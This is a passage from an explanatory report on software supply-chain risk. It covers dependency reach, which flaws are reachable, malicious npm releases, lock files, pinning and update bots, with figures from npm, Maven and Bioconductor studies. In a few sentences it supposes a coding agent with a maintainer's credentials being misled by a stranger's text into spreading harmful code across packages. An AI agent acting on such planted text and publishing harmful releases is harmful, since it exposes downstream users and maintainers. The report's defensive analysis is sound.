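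| crates.io (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.7–1.3 |

Java's average is by far the highest, even though npm is known for tiny packages that depend on other tiny packages. But with only 50 projects, a few extreme cases, including one with an amplification of 198.5, pull the Java average up. Half of the Java projects had an amplification of 4 or less.

The comparison with npm is also uneven. Arafat included development tools for npm projects but counted only what Java projects need to compile and run. Including the tools raises npm's count of direct dependencies and may well lower its ratio. The average project needed almost the same total number of packages on npm (83.7) as on Maven Central (80.3).

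Amplification describes how many packages a typical popular project brings in. The number of projects that need a particular package can be far larger or smaller, so Arafat's further conclusion, that a vulnerable Java package can affect over 24 times more projects than its direct dependents suggest, doesn't follow. The study is better evidence of how much code developers accept from strangers than of how many projects a flaw in one package would reach.

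A much larger study, *Decoding Dependency Risks* (Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues, 2025), followed the dependencies of the latest releases of 635,003 packages in an August 2024 snapshot of Maven Central. It found known vulnerabilities in the direct dependencies of 31.39 percent of the packages and in the transitive dependencies of 62.89 percent, with 64.96 percent having at least one of the two. Yet only about 0.5 percent of the registry's 14.5 million releases had a known vulnerability of their own.

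Nachuma and colleagues stopped after three levels of transitive dependencies. The third level raised the share only from 60.20 to 62.89 percent, so a deeper search would probably add little. Most of the exposure comes from packages fairly close to the one a developer chose.

An agent's mistake isn't necessarily three times as dangerous in Java as in npm, even though Java's figure is 65 percent and npm's is 21.6 percent. Java packages usually pin their dependencies, so old vulnerable releases stay in use long after a fix is available. Pinning would also slow the spread of a new malicious release. The methods differ too, because Nachuma and colleagues followed the recorded links, which can lead to versions that a real installation would leave out when two packages require different versions of the same dependency.

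### One link that carries a quarter of a collection

An average doesn't show how many packages can depend on a single link. Bioconductor, a collection of packages for analyzing biological data, is small enough to trace completely. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) mapped its 2,030 packages and the 9,496 links between them in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*. They treated 1,416 packages as final products and examined how many of those would fail if one link broke.

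In the main example, breaking one link made 442 packages fail, including 342 (24 percent) of the 1,416 final packages. In the model, a package fails if it loses any dependency, and so does everything that needs it. Nobody repairs the link or finds a replacement. Real maintainers would, so the result is a worst case for an ordinary breakage.

The strict rule is more realistic for harmful code, since one bad dependency is enough to bring it in, however many good ones a package has. If the package at the receiving end of that link took in a backdoor and passed it on, the same 442 packages would be exposed, including the package itself.

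The link lies on 221,031 different routes between the packages at the bottom of the network and the final products. It is easy to overlook because it is one of 9,496 links and only one package uses it directly. A maintainer who lets an agent change one line in a dependency list may see only that line. Before the merge, a program could check the list of dependents in a few seconds and show much more of what the change could affect.

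The 24 percent figure isn't typical, because Niu and colleagues chose this link to illustrate their method, and the link comes from a specialized collection whose packages depend heavily on one another. Still, the figure is close to the 20 to 25 percent of npm that Zimmermann and colleagues found downstream of each of the five packages with the greatest reach.

### Shared maintainers

Two packages can be connected through their publisher even when neither depends on the other. In the invented example, if the same person publishes Rounding and Calendar, someone who steals that person's password can put harmful code into both at once. Replacing only one of them would not remove the risk to Shop.

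Zimmermann and colleagues measure a maintainer's reach by combining the reach of all the packages that person can publish. In 2018, 391 npm maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers.

A coding agent running with a maintainer's credentials may be able to publish every package that the maintainer can. If a stranger's text misleads the agent while it is working on a minor package, the damage could spread to the maintainer's other packages. Giving the agent access to one project at a time would prevent this, though it is less convenient for someone with dozens of packages.

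Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, model a related risk for Rust: what happens when a developer leaves. A package's chance of failure in their model is

$$1 - \sqrt{c \times d}$$

where *c* is the share of its recent work that came from developers who are still active, and *d* is the share of its direct dependencies that still work. With half of the developers' work and two-thirds of the dependencies remaining, the chance of failure is about 42 percent. The loss of either one completely makes failure certain.

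Their small example has four packages. One developer does all the work on package 1, a quarter of the work on package 2, and none on packages 3 and 4. Packages 2 and 4 depend only on package 1, and package 3 depends on both of them. If the developer leaves, package 1 fails. Packages 2 and 4 then fail because they have lost their only dependency, and package 3 fails after them.

Schueller and Wachs ran this calculation for every developer in the Rust network of January 2022, removing one at a time and weighting the failures by downloads. Ten people accounted for 43 percent of the total risk. Counting dependents alone would miss part of this risk, because some of the ten packages most important for passing on failures were not in the top 100 by number of dependents.

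The model describes what happens when developers leave, so it shouldn't be used to estimate what a stolen password or a misled agent could do. A package decays slowly after a developer leaves, and others may step in, whereas a malicious release takes effect at once. The model also weights people by how much code they contribute, but someone who wrote almost nothing can do great harm if they have the right to publish. Zimmermann and colleagues' count of publishing rights is therefore the better measure here, although it is eight years old. Both studies find that a few people matter to a great many packages, which would be true whether or not those people used agents.

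### Software that the counts leave out

The biggest gap is private software, because registries don't list the company websites and phone apps that install their packages. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite estimates that 80 to 90 percent of commercial software relies on open-source components. Little of that software appears in any of these networks, yet much of the harm would occur there. A package with no dependents on npm may still be part of a hospital's booking system, and counting dependents would make an agent's mistake in that package look harmless.

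He et al. had no data on applications, so they used downloads as a partial substitute. Download counts include private users but are a poor measure of how many there are. An automated build may download the same package many times a day, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once for thousands of computers. PyPI stopped providing official download counts through its own service partly for these reasons.

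A company can trace the dependencies of its own programs to learn which packages it relies on, but not how many others rely on them. Niu and colleagues found that in 1,620 artificial networks, tracing 7 percent of the final products back to their origins was enough, on average, to find 90 percent of the packages at the bottom. Getting a stable ranking of the most important links required tracing 88 percent. Finding the packages at the bottom can be harder in real software, as in Bioconductor, where tracing 20 percent of the final products revealed only 48 of the 91 such packages.

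Zimmermann and colleagues also normally leave development tools out of their counts of reach, because installing a package does not install the tools its author used to make it. When they included packages that used a tool directly in development, one tool that an attacker had compromised in 2018 had a reach of more than 100,000 packages. Most of the dependencies that agents add are testing and development tools, so the usual counts of reach are least complete for the packages that agents choose most often.

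## How much downstream exposure is real

A program that depends on a flawed package isn't necessarily vulnerable. A package consists mostly of functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can run, or call. If a coding agent makes a mistake in one function, attackers can usually exploit the mistake only in programs that call that function, directly or through other packages.

Suppose the invented package Rounding has one function that rounds prices to the nearest cent and another that spells out amounts in words for printed checks. In release 1.2.1, an agent introduces a flaw into the check-writing function. Shop's customers have the flaw on their computers, but no attacker can get to it through Shop, because Currency calls only the price function. For Shop, only the price function is reachable code, meaning code that a dependent can actually call. A count of the packages downstream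 of Rounding would still include Currency, Invoice and Shop.

### Three tests on npm

Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, measured how often npm packages can reach the flaws in their dependencies. Their program, VulTracer, counts a direct dependent as affected only if it passes three tests:

1. It imports the package, which means that its code loads at least one of the package's files.
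2. It calls at least one function in the package.
3. It calls a function that contains the vulnerability.

A package further downstream counts if its own calls lead to the vulnerable function through a package that VulTracer has already marked as affected.

Checking a whole registry this way is feasible because a published npm release never changes. VulTracer analyzes each release once, recording the functions it offers and the outside functions it calls, and then joins these records along each chain of dependencies. Pu and colleagues applied it to 34.7 million releases of 3.3 million packages and to 27 publicly known vulnerabilities. Six were in packages among the ten most downloaded on npm, and the researchers chose the other 21 to cover different kinds of weakness.

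The table shows how many direct dependents passed each test. It counts releases, so a dependent with many releases appears many times.

| Package with the vulnerability | Direct dependents | Import the package | Call any function in it | Call the vulnerable function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lodash | 396,112 | 66.7% | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| minimatch | 38,112 | 75.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| semver | 139,257 | 79.8% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
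| debug | 70,297 | 77.0% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Average of all 27 vulnerabilities | – | 57.7% | 45.7% | 32.5% |

On average, 42 percent of a package's direct dependents list it but never load it in their code. Some of them may still use it, because developers run many tools as commands instead of loading them, and VulTracer's tests would not detect that.

The large difference between lodash and debug comes from what the packages do. lodash is a collection of general-purpose tools. Its dependents called 242 different lodash functions, and the vulnerable one, which fills in text templates, ranked 49th, with only 0.3 percent of the calls. debug mainly prints messages that help programmers find errors, and the vulnerability was in the function that prints them. Of the dependents that called anything in debug, 98 percent called that function.

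Agents' mistakes should follow the same pattern. A function that an agent has just added has no callers yet, so a flaw in it endangers nobody downstream until dependents start to call it, while a flaw in an old, central function affects all existing callers as soon as they install the release. A maintainer deciding how carefully to read an agent's change could therefore learn more from how many dependents call the edited function than from how many depend on the package as a whole.

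The 32.5 percent average gives a package with 11 direct dependents the same weight as lodash. Among the combined dependents of all 27 vulnerabilities, about 27 percent call the vulnerable function. But lodash accounts for more than half of the combined dependents, and without it the share is about 58 percent, so no single percentage is a good prediction for the next flaw.

Pu and colleagues then followed the vulnerabilities through longer dependency chains. On average, 68.28 percent of the packages flagged by a package-level search could not reach the vulnerable code. The share was 54 percent for debug, 72 percent for lodash and 94 percent for minimatch.

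The 68 percent figure for lodash probably understates how many warnings from an ordinary package-level count are false. The longer search began only with direct dependents that had already passed all three tests. An ordinary count would begin with every direct dependent, and only 2.9 percent of those call the vulnerable function.

Flaws also spread only a short distance through dependencies. VulTracer found 96.59 percent of affected packages within four steps of the vulnerable package and none beyond eight, while a package-level search followed some chains for 32 steps.

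Pu and colleagues also checked VulTracer's results by hand on 12 programs. npm's checking tool gave 53 warnings about these programs, of which 21 were correct. VulTracer kept all 21 and removed 30 of the 32 false ones.

### A much lower share in Java

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, examined about 3 million releases published on Maven Central, the main Java registry, between September 2021 and September 2022. More than a million had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. (The paper gives the share as about a third in one place and 40 percent in another.) Less than 1 percent of all releases could reach the vulnerable code. Among releases with a vulnerable dependency, the share was 1.2 percent, which is the figure to compare with the roughly 32 percent that remained on npm.

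The number of dependents was again a poor guide to the number affected. A vulnerability in netty-codec-http, a networking package, was in the dependencies of 142,177 releases, but only 90 could reach the vulnerable code. A vulnerability in dom4j, which reads XML files, was in the dependencies of 47,820 releases, and 1,438 could reach it.

Counting methods explain some of the gap between npm and Maven. Pu and colleagues averaged results across 27 selected vulnerabilities and started from confirmed cases, whereas Mir and colleagues counted every release with a vulnerable dependency. But the gap remains even among direct dependencies alone. About 27 percent of direct dependents on npm called the vulnerable function, compared with about 2 percent of the Maven releases that had a vulnerable direct dependency.

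Package size is a likely reason. The most common Maven vulnerabilities were in large packages, such as jackson-databind and netty. Most dependents probably use only a small part of these packages, as with lodash. npm has many small packages that do one thing, such as debug.

The studies also identified vulnerable functions differently. Pu and colleagues identified them by hand, while Mir and colleagues used the functions that each vulnerability's fix changed. A vulnerability whose fix Mir and colleagues could not find might therefore add to the number of flagged releases but never to the number of affected ones. These explanations are partly guesswork, since neither study compares how much vulnerable code is reachable in different registries.

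A second Maven study also found a low share, which suggests that the result is not just due to one method. *Propagation-Based Vulnerability Impact Assessment for Software Supply Chains* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 vulnerabilities through the whole registry and ruled out 97.8 percent of downstream projects and 99.2 percent of releases. These percentages are a little misleading because many of the excluded releases depend on a safe version of the package. Of the releases that depended on a vulnerable version, about 5 percent could reach the vulnerable code.

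*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports a result for Go programs that is closer to npm's. In 12 finished programs, checking whether the vulnerable functions were present removed an average of 74.4 percent of the warnings.

If an agent introduces a flaw into a package with 100,000 others downstream, roughly 27,000 to 32,000 of them could reach the flaw at npm's average rates, or 1,200 to 5,000 at Maven's. The count for a particular flaw could easily fall outside both ranges.

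### A score for how far a flaw carries

The usual severity score for vulnerabilities, CVSS, describes how dangerous a vulnerability is in itself, not how far it carries. Ruan and colleagues propose a second score for that purpose, the Vulnerability Propagation Scoring System (VPSS), which runs from 0 to 10. With their settings, the formula is

$$\text{VPSS} = 10\left(1 - e^{-2BD}\right)$$

where *B* stands for breadth and *D* for depth:

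$$B = \ln(1 + 500s) \qquad D = 1 + \frac{L_{\text{max}} + L_{\text{avg}}}{20}$$

Here *s* is a weighted sum of the shares of the registry's projects and releases that can reach the vulnerable code, with direct dependents given twice the weight of indirect ones. The two *L* terms are the maximum and average lengths of the affected chains, in steps.

The highest score among the 100 vulnerabilities was 7.35, for one in Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. It reached 382 other projects through dependency chains of up to seven steps. Most of the other scores were low.

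The Hadoop score fell to 6.86 over about two years. Scores fall when dependents move to repaired releases, but they also fall when the registry grows, because *s* is based on shares of the registry. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that any dependents have moved. Ruan and colleagues also set the weights by hand, and their formula would give a score of about 9 from the counts they print for Hadoop. VPSS seems more useful for a rough ranking than as a measurement.

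### Calls that the analysis misses

All three large studies, on npm and Maven, rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. Static analysis can miss a function call if the program chooses the function only while running, as JavaScript programs often do.

To see how much VulTracer misses, Pu and colleagues ran several projects' tests and recorded the calls between packages. VulTracer had found 274 of the 421 calls, or 65 percent. They therefore describe their counts of affected packages as a lower bound.

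A longer chain gives VulTracer more chances to miss a call. If it had a 65 percent chance of finding each step, independently of the others, it would find only about 18 percent of four-step chains. It should do better in practice, because a package often calls a dependency in several places and finding one of those calls can be enough. Still, npm flaws may seem to stop after a few steps partly because the analysis misses calls.

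Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, found much worse results for two Python programs. They analyzed the programs' own code with a tool called Joern and then ran the programs. In one, 113 of the 123 functions that the analysis had classed as unreachable actually ran. In the other, 19 of 24 did. One missed call can make every function reached through it look unreachable, and adding four missing calls to the analysis made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

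These programs aren't typical, since the researchers picked two for which Joern's results differed from a hand-drawn map of calls. But all five possible security problems that the analysis had dismissed were in functions that ran. A team that lets a tool or a coding agent close warnings about "unreachable" code could make the same mistake.

Missed calls would have to be extremely common to overturn the Maven result. If Mir and colleagues had missed nine of every ten affected releases, the true share would still be only 12 percent. They also chose to include calls that might never happen, which raises the count. The npm result is less certain because the measured share is much higher and JavaScript is harder to analyze.

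### Reachable code that nobody can exploit

Reachability can also overstate the danger. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as affected only if an attacker can get input to the vulnerable code and the program can be in a state that triggers the flaw.

Both conditions held for a 2014 version of nginx, a web server, that used a release of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed vulnerability. Anyone who could connect to the server could trigger the flaw. A recent version of the database MongoDB includes a vulnerable release of Brotli, a compression package, and code that can call it. But MongoDB's default settings do not use Brotli for network messages, so an attacker cannot get input to the flaw. An analysis that only follows calls would treat the two programs alike.

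In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 75 cases in which a real project depended on a package with a known vulnerability. The vulnerability affected the project in 22 cases, or 29 percent. In 38 cases, the project could not reach the vulnerable code. The experts ruled out the remaining 15 for other reasons, such as the project's settings, its runtime environment, or the vulnerable code being missing from the installed package.

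The cases came from popular projects whose developers had proposed a dependency change that mentioned the vulnerability, so they aren't a random sample of warnings. They were also hard to judge. Five experts first labeled the same 15 cases independently, agreed only moderately well, and had to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

Coding agents can help with these judgments but make many errors. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in Shi and colleagues' test, gave the correct answer about 89 percent of the time but missed 27 percent of the projects that were actually affected. Barsch and colleagues tested newer models on 54 harder cases, some with no known vulnerability. Agents working alone scored only 56 to 67 percent on balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of case equal weight. The best result rose to 82 percent when other agents checked the first agent's evidence.

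### Why malicious releases carry further

A project that never calls a flawed function in one of its dependencies is usually safe from that flaw, but a malicious release may still harm it. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) distinguishes three points when harmful code can run: when someone installs the package, when a program imports it, and when a program calls a particular function. Only the third requires the kind of call that VulTracer looks for.

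npm automatically runs a package's installation scripts with the user's full privileges, as *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains. This happens before any program has used the package. Only 2.2 percent of packages have such scripts, so their sudden appearance in a familiar package is a good reason to look more closely.

A package can pass on harm without containing harmful code itself. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes eight malicious PyPI packages that merely imported a malicious dependency.

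A malicious release of lodash could affect far more projects than the flaw in it, which was reachable from 2.9 percent of direct dependents. Harmful code that ran on import would affect the 66.7 percent that load lodash. If it ran during installation, it could affect every dependent that installed the release, up to 34 times as many as could reach the flaw. For debug, the share would rise only from 72 to 100 percent, because most of its direct dependents already call the vulnerable function.

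Being many steps removed from a malicious package offers little protection. An installation fetches the whole dependency tree, so a malicious release ten steps away can run its installation script just as a direct dependency can. Package-level counts of dependents greatly overstate how many packages most flaws affect, but they are a sensible upper limit for a malicious release.

The main difference between an agent's mistake and sabotage is that the damage from a mistake depends on who calls the weakened function, whereas the code in a malicious release can run on every computer that installs it.

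A malicious installation script also runs on developers' computers and build servers, which may hold passwords and publishing rights. Removing listed but unused dependencies is therefore worthwhile, even if every reachability check classifies their vulnerabilities as harmless.

Some sabotage reaches dependents only under the same conditions as an accidental flaw. A backdoor inside an ordinary function does nothing until a program calls that function, so the three tests apply to it too. But whoever planted it may have chosen a function that many dependents call, so the averages for accidental flaws could understate its effect.

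## How quickly a new release is installed

A new release reaches a program only when a person, a bot or a coding agent runs an installation that allows the new version. This can take minutes or more than a year, depending on how the project is set up.

### What brings a release in

A new release is installed fastest when a project accepts a range of versions and installs its dependencies from scratch. Many projects use build servers that start each build on a clean machine and reinstall every dependency, and a busy project may run dozens of builds a day. If nothing fixes the exact versions, the first build after a release will install it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes malicious releases that entered build pipelines within minutes, before any person or scanner had looked at them. The project's own files don't change in such a case, so there is no pull request to review.

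A lock file closes this route only for the packages it lists. When someone adds another package, the package manager immediately installs its newest allowed release, along with any dependencies that aren't already listed.

Lock files also work only if the installation follows them, so a team can keep a lock file and still install new releases without noticing. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares seven package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages. npm's ordinary install command uses the lock file, but if the file conflicts with the project's dependency list, npm silently picks other versions. A stricter command, `npm ci`, stops with an error instead. Pipenv, a package manager for Python, can choose new versions during an ordinary installation and then rewrite the lock file to match.

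Gamage and colleagues also counted how many active open-source projects keep a lock file with their code. They looked at projects that started between 2019 and 2024 and had at least ten contributors.

| Language (package manager) | Projects | Share with a lock file |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,188 | 99.7% |
| JavaScript (npm or pnpm) | 1,916 | 89.2% |
| Python (Poetry) | 314 | 83.8% |
| Rust (Cargo) | 1,089 | 70.9% |
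| Java (Gradle) | 323 | 0.9% |

The JavaScript figure combines the 53 percent of projects with npm's own lock file and the 36 percent with that of pnpm, a rival package manager. He and colleagues found npm's lock file in 44 percent of their GitHub projects, reasonably close to the 53 percent here. Java's figure is less alarming than it looks because most Java projects pin their dependencies anyway. Gradle creates a lock file only if a developer asks for one.

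In some projects, an update bot keeps the pins and lock files current by checking for new releases and opening a pull request to adopt each one. Other projects adopt a new release only when someone decides to update.

### Ranges and pins over time

He et al. traced the history of the version rules in 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. The use of ranges grew for years, but since about 2020 developers have been pinning more. Ranges are still the most common choice, followed by pins, and fewer than 1 percent of the rules are anything else.

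He and colleagues link the shift to growing worry about malicious releases. That worry may explain part of the shift, but it can't explain all of it, because the share of projects that used only ranges peaked in 2018, two years before the earliest well-known incident they mention.

By default, npm specifies dependencies as version ranges, whereas Maven pins each one to a single version. He and colleagues describe PyPI as another registry where most packages use ranges. A new release, good or bad, should therefore spread much faster through npm and PyPI than through Maven.

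### Update bots: hours or days

The most common update bot is GitHub's Dependabot. The main study of how developers use it, *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), covers 1,823 projects. Of the schedules developers declared for checking for updates, 56.2 percent were daily, 7 percent were monthly, and most of the rest were presumably weekly. Developers merged 70 percent of the bot's ordinary pull requests, half of them within about four hours.

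A daily check finds a new release half a day after publication on average. With another four hours for the merge, a typical project that checks daily could have the release in its main code within a day of publication. Checking weekly would add about three days.

Third-party tools automatically merged 8.17 percent of Dependabot's pull requests. Developers needed these tools because GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, saying it would let malicious dependencies spread without maintainers' supervision.

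The 8.17 percent probably understates how many updates developers merge without reading. In a survey of 131 Dependabot users, 85 percent agreed that they respond fast when an update can be safely merged, and for many of them "safe" seems to mean that the tests pass. Passing tests are weak evidence against a malicious release, because its author usually wants the package to keep working.

Bots seem to help projects stay up to date. In 613 npm projects, dependencies were on average 49 days behind the newest version when the project adopted Dependabot, and 25 days behind three months later. The median fell from 14 days to under 4. But the average had already dropped from 74 days to 49 in the three months before adoption, so some of these teams were catching up without the bot. A regression that accounted for this trend still showed a sudden drop of about 31 days at adoption.

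Projects with a bot can also skip releases. The researchers examined ten pull requests that developers had responded to but never merged. Dependabot had closed nine of them because a newer release had come out or someone had already upgraded by hand. A team that waits a week to upgrade may therefore skip a bad release, going straight from the one before it to the one after.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,462 of the most popular repositories on GitHub from July 2025 to April 2026. The median merge time for Dependabot's pull requests was 10.9 hours in repositories that made the bot wait before proposing new releases, and 19.2 hours in the others. The study took a median for each repository first, which gives a quiet project as much weight as a busy one, so these figures don't show that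 merging has slowed since 2022.

By then GitHub offered its own automatic merging, and about 14 percent of the repositories had used it on at least one of the bot's pull requests. This is a share of repositories, so it can't be compared with the 8.17 percent of pull requests either.

Most projects don't use Dependabot for routine updates. Tanaka and colleagues found a Dependabot configuration file in only 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories. Some of the others use a different bot, and some hold documentation or other material with nothing to update. Even the fast projects have been slower by default since July 2026, because Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a routine update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

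### Java packages and websites: months

Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, measured how old pinned versions get. They took the 500 most popular Java libraries in a May 2023 snapshot and looked at the latest release of every package that depended on them. They counted a pin as stale if a newer version of the library with the same major version number was already available when the dependent package came out.

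Of 244,819 direct dependents, 61 percent had at least one stale pin. The stale versions were a median of 370 days and seven versions behind. Among indirect dependents, 83 percent had a stale pin, with medians of 427 days and nine versions. (These medians leave out dependencies that were up to date, so the typical Java dependency is younger than a year.)

Indirect dependencies are only about two months more out of date than direct ones, even though a new release has to pass through several maintainers who each wait for their own next release. The delays apparently don't add up in full along a chain.

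A dependent that is seven versions behind also skips six releases when it upgrades to the latest version. If one of those six was malicious, or contained an agent's mistake that a later release fixed, the dependent never installs it.

Websites can be just as slow to get new releases. Developers usually combine a site's own code and the packages it needs into a few files, called bundles, which each visitor's browser downloads. The packages in a bundle don't change until someone rebuilds the site and puts the new version online.

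For *Insecure Ingredients?*, Swierzy, Ohm and Meier (2025) scanned 100,000 popular websites daily for six weeks, starting in November 2024. They identified the package versions in each site's bundled code by comparing its structure with that of known releases. Slightly more than 18 percent of the sites updated a bundled package within 16 weeks of a release, and more than 76 percent did not. In a smaller group of sites, where the developers' use of pnpm made the versions easier to identify, only 0.6 percent updated within four weeks and 7.7 percent within 16.

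These numbers are rough. The method identified the right version in 82 percent of cases on real websites, although Swierzy and colleagues then dropped the packages it handled badly. The six-week scan may also have missed sites that update only every few months. Even so, a bad release available for only a day or two would have reached very few of these sites.

Some websites instead load packages from a public hosting service each time someone opens a page. The link can specify an exact version or follow the latest one, and about half of the links to two such services, jsDelivr and unpkg, followed the latest. Among packages from hosting services that did update, most did so within a week of the release. A link that follows the latest version can cause a visitor's browser to run new code that nobody at the website has tested or knows about.

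The studies can't be used to rank registries by how quickly new releases are installed, because they measure delay in different ways. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026) reviews this research and lists measures based on days, on the number of versions missed and on how long an update has gone unused. The studies it covers for npm, Maven and Docker (which distributes complete software environments) found that dependencies fall further behind over time, but they don't show how much slower one registry is than another.

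### A year of npm, replayed

Pinning is the obvious way to slow down a new release. He and colleagues tested how well it works by replaying a year of npm's history:

1. They took the dependency lists of their 20,000 projects as of September 12, 2022. For each one they made a second copy that pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range had allowed.
2. They used an undocumented npm option that picks versions as if it were an earlier date, and worked out the full dependency tree for both copies.
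3. They repeated this for four later dates, 90 days apart, ending on September 7, 2023. The lists stayed the same, so any change in a tree came from new releases.
4. In each tree they counted the links that had a version range, since each of these could let in a malicious release automatically. They also counted four other things that pinning might improve or worsen.

The table shows the averages over all five dates, leaving out development tools.

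| Average per project | Original version rules | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links with a version range | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning every direct dependency removed only about 1 percent of the version ranges. A typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and people outside the project write the version rules for the transitive ones. Pinning also led to 27 percent more dependencies with a known vulnerability and 47 percent more that were out of date.

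Those downsides are close to a worst case. The simulated developers started with the oldest version they had allowed and didn't update it for a year. Real developers could pin the newest version and update it every month.

Averages hide differences between small and large projects, so He and colleagues also fitted a regression:

$$\ln(M+1) = aP + b\ln G + cP\ln G + \text{project effect} + \text{date effect}$$

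*M* is one of the five counts, *P* is 1 for the pinned copy and 0 for the original, and *G* is the number of packages in the tree. The project and date effects control for anything specific to one project or one date. The effect of pinning is *a* + *c* ln *G*, so it can vary with the size of the tree.

For the number of links with a range, *a* was −0.519 and *c* was 0.084. Pinning removes about 28 percent of the ranges in a tree of 10 packages and about 12 percent in a tree of 100. The benefit reaches zero at 498 packages, and about a quarter of the GitHub projects have trees at least that large. In a tree of 1,000, the pinned copy has about 6 percent more ranges than the original.

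The paper's title calls pinning futile, and the evidence for that is strong. The claim that pinning does harm in large dependency trees has weaker support. Large trees account for much of the average number of ranges, and that average still fell slightly, so any harm is probably small. The exact figure of 498 also depends on the shape of the formula, so it doesn't justify treating a project with 480 packages differently from one with 520.

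### How a pin can add ranges

The increase in large trees comes from how npm handles conflicting version requirements. When two packages need the same dependency, npm installs a single version if one meets both packages' requirements, and otherwise installs two.

In the invented example, suppose Shop starts to use Rounding directly. Shop accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0, Currency needs at least 1.3.0, and the newest release is 1.4.0. npm installs one copy of 1.4.0 for both. This example has two links with a range, one from Shop to Rounding and one from Currency to Rounding.

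Shop's developers then pin Rounding at 1.2.0. Currency can't use that version, so npm installs 1.2.0 for Shop and 1.4.0 for Currency. The old version needs two small packages that the new one has dropped, and it accepts a range of versions for each. Three links now have a range: a malicious Rounding 1.4.1 would still get in through Currency, and a malicious release of either small package could too.

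This probably wouldn't happen with most other package managers, which have to settle on one version of each package. For those, He and colleagues expect pinning to bring a small benefit and no increase in exposure, but more version conflicts that developers have to resolve by hand. They describe allowing multiple versions of a package as unique to npm, which may be too strong, since Gamage and colleagues mention Rust lock files that list several versions of one dependency. Maven also differs from npm in that pins are already normal there, so a project is less exposed to version ranges set by other packages' maintainers.

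The simulation also says little about projects that install from a lock file, since they don't take in the automatic updates it counts.

### Should developers pin?

Security specialists tend to favor pinning as a defense against malicious releases. A survey of 17 experts and 134 developers, cited by He et al., ranked it among the three most cost-effective protections against supply chain attacks. A widely used security checklist from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, includes it among 18 good practices.

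Many npm developers object to pinning dependencies to exact versions. In a 2020 survey, most preferred version ranges, and npm developers generally see a pin as a sign of a problem that someone will have to clean up later. They point out that pins also block fixes.

Vikram and colleagues' data support the second group on ordinary flaws. They compared 46,365 possible upgrades from a stale version to the newest compatible one. The number of known vulnerabilities stayed the same in 87 percent of cases, fell in 10 percent and rose in 3 percent. This comparison favors upgrading because people have had less time to find flaws in new versions. To reduce that bias, the researchers used a snapshot about a year and a half old.

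No one in this dispute seems to have counted how many real malicious releases pins have kept out, so how well pins protect against them is unsettled. Vikram and colleagues counted vulnerabilities, and He and colleagues counted ways a malicious release could enter.

Separating finished applications from packages resolves part of the disagreement. For an application, a lock file is better than pinning direct dependencies, because it fixes the versions of transitive dependencies too. He and colleagues recommend it. Someone still has to update the lock file regularly, or the application ends up with the same old vulnerabilities as it would with a neglected pin.

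The choice is harder for a package, because its version rules affect everyone who depends on it. If Currency's maintainers pin Rounding and read each new release before accepting it, they protect Shop too. But Shop is stuck with any flaws in the pinned version if they forget about it. Ranges are probably the better default for maintainers who know they won't keep up with new releases, including most people with a hobby project. He and colleagues go further and argue that security ratings shouldn't reward pins at all. That seems right for npm, where a pin by itself is weak evidence of how well a project is protected.

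How much a pin delays a new release also depends on whether a person or a bot updates the pin. If a project pins every dependency but lets a bot merge each update as soon as the tests pass, it installs new releases only a few hours later than a project that uses version ranges, or a few days later with the bot's new default settings.

### Do agents install releases faster than people?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The available evidence is indirect and points both ways.

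Agents appear to choose older versions than humans do, judging by the choices of vulnerable versions that Singla and colleagues compared. But listing an old version number as a dependency doesn't always install an old version. If an agent remembers Rounding 1.2.0 and writes a range that starts there, npm installs the newest release below 2.0.0. The agent's outdated memory keeps the project on an old release only if the agent pins an exact version or remembers a version from before a major change.

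When an agent adds a dependency without naming a version, a fresh installation normally takes the newest release. Twist and Zhang found that agents named no version for 217 of the 1,237 Python dependencies they added. In JavaScript and Go, agents always gave a version or a range.

Agents may matter more because of how often they install dependencies. An agent in the cloud often starts each task on a clean machine and has to install the project's dependencies before it can run the tests. A developer on a laptop might install them once a month. If the project has no lock file, each installation is another chance to pick up a bad release in the first few hours after it is published. The release affects the project's customers only if it also gets into a build they receive.

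The missing measurement, how old each version was when an agent or a person chose it, wouldn't be hard to make. Singla and colleagues already have the chosen versions and the date of each pull request, so they would only need to add the release dates. A fair comparison would also need agents and people doing similar work in the same projects.

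## Copied code and repeated mistakes that dependency records miss

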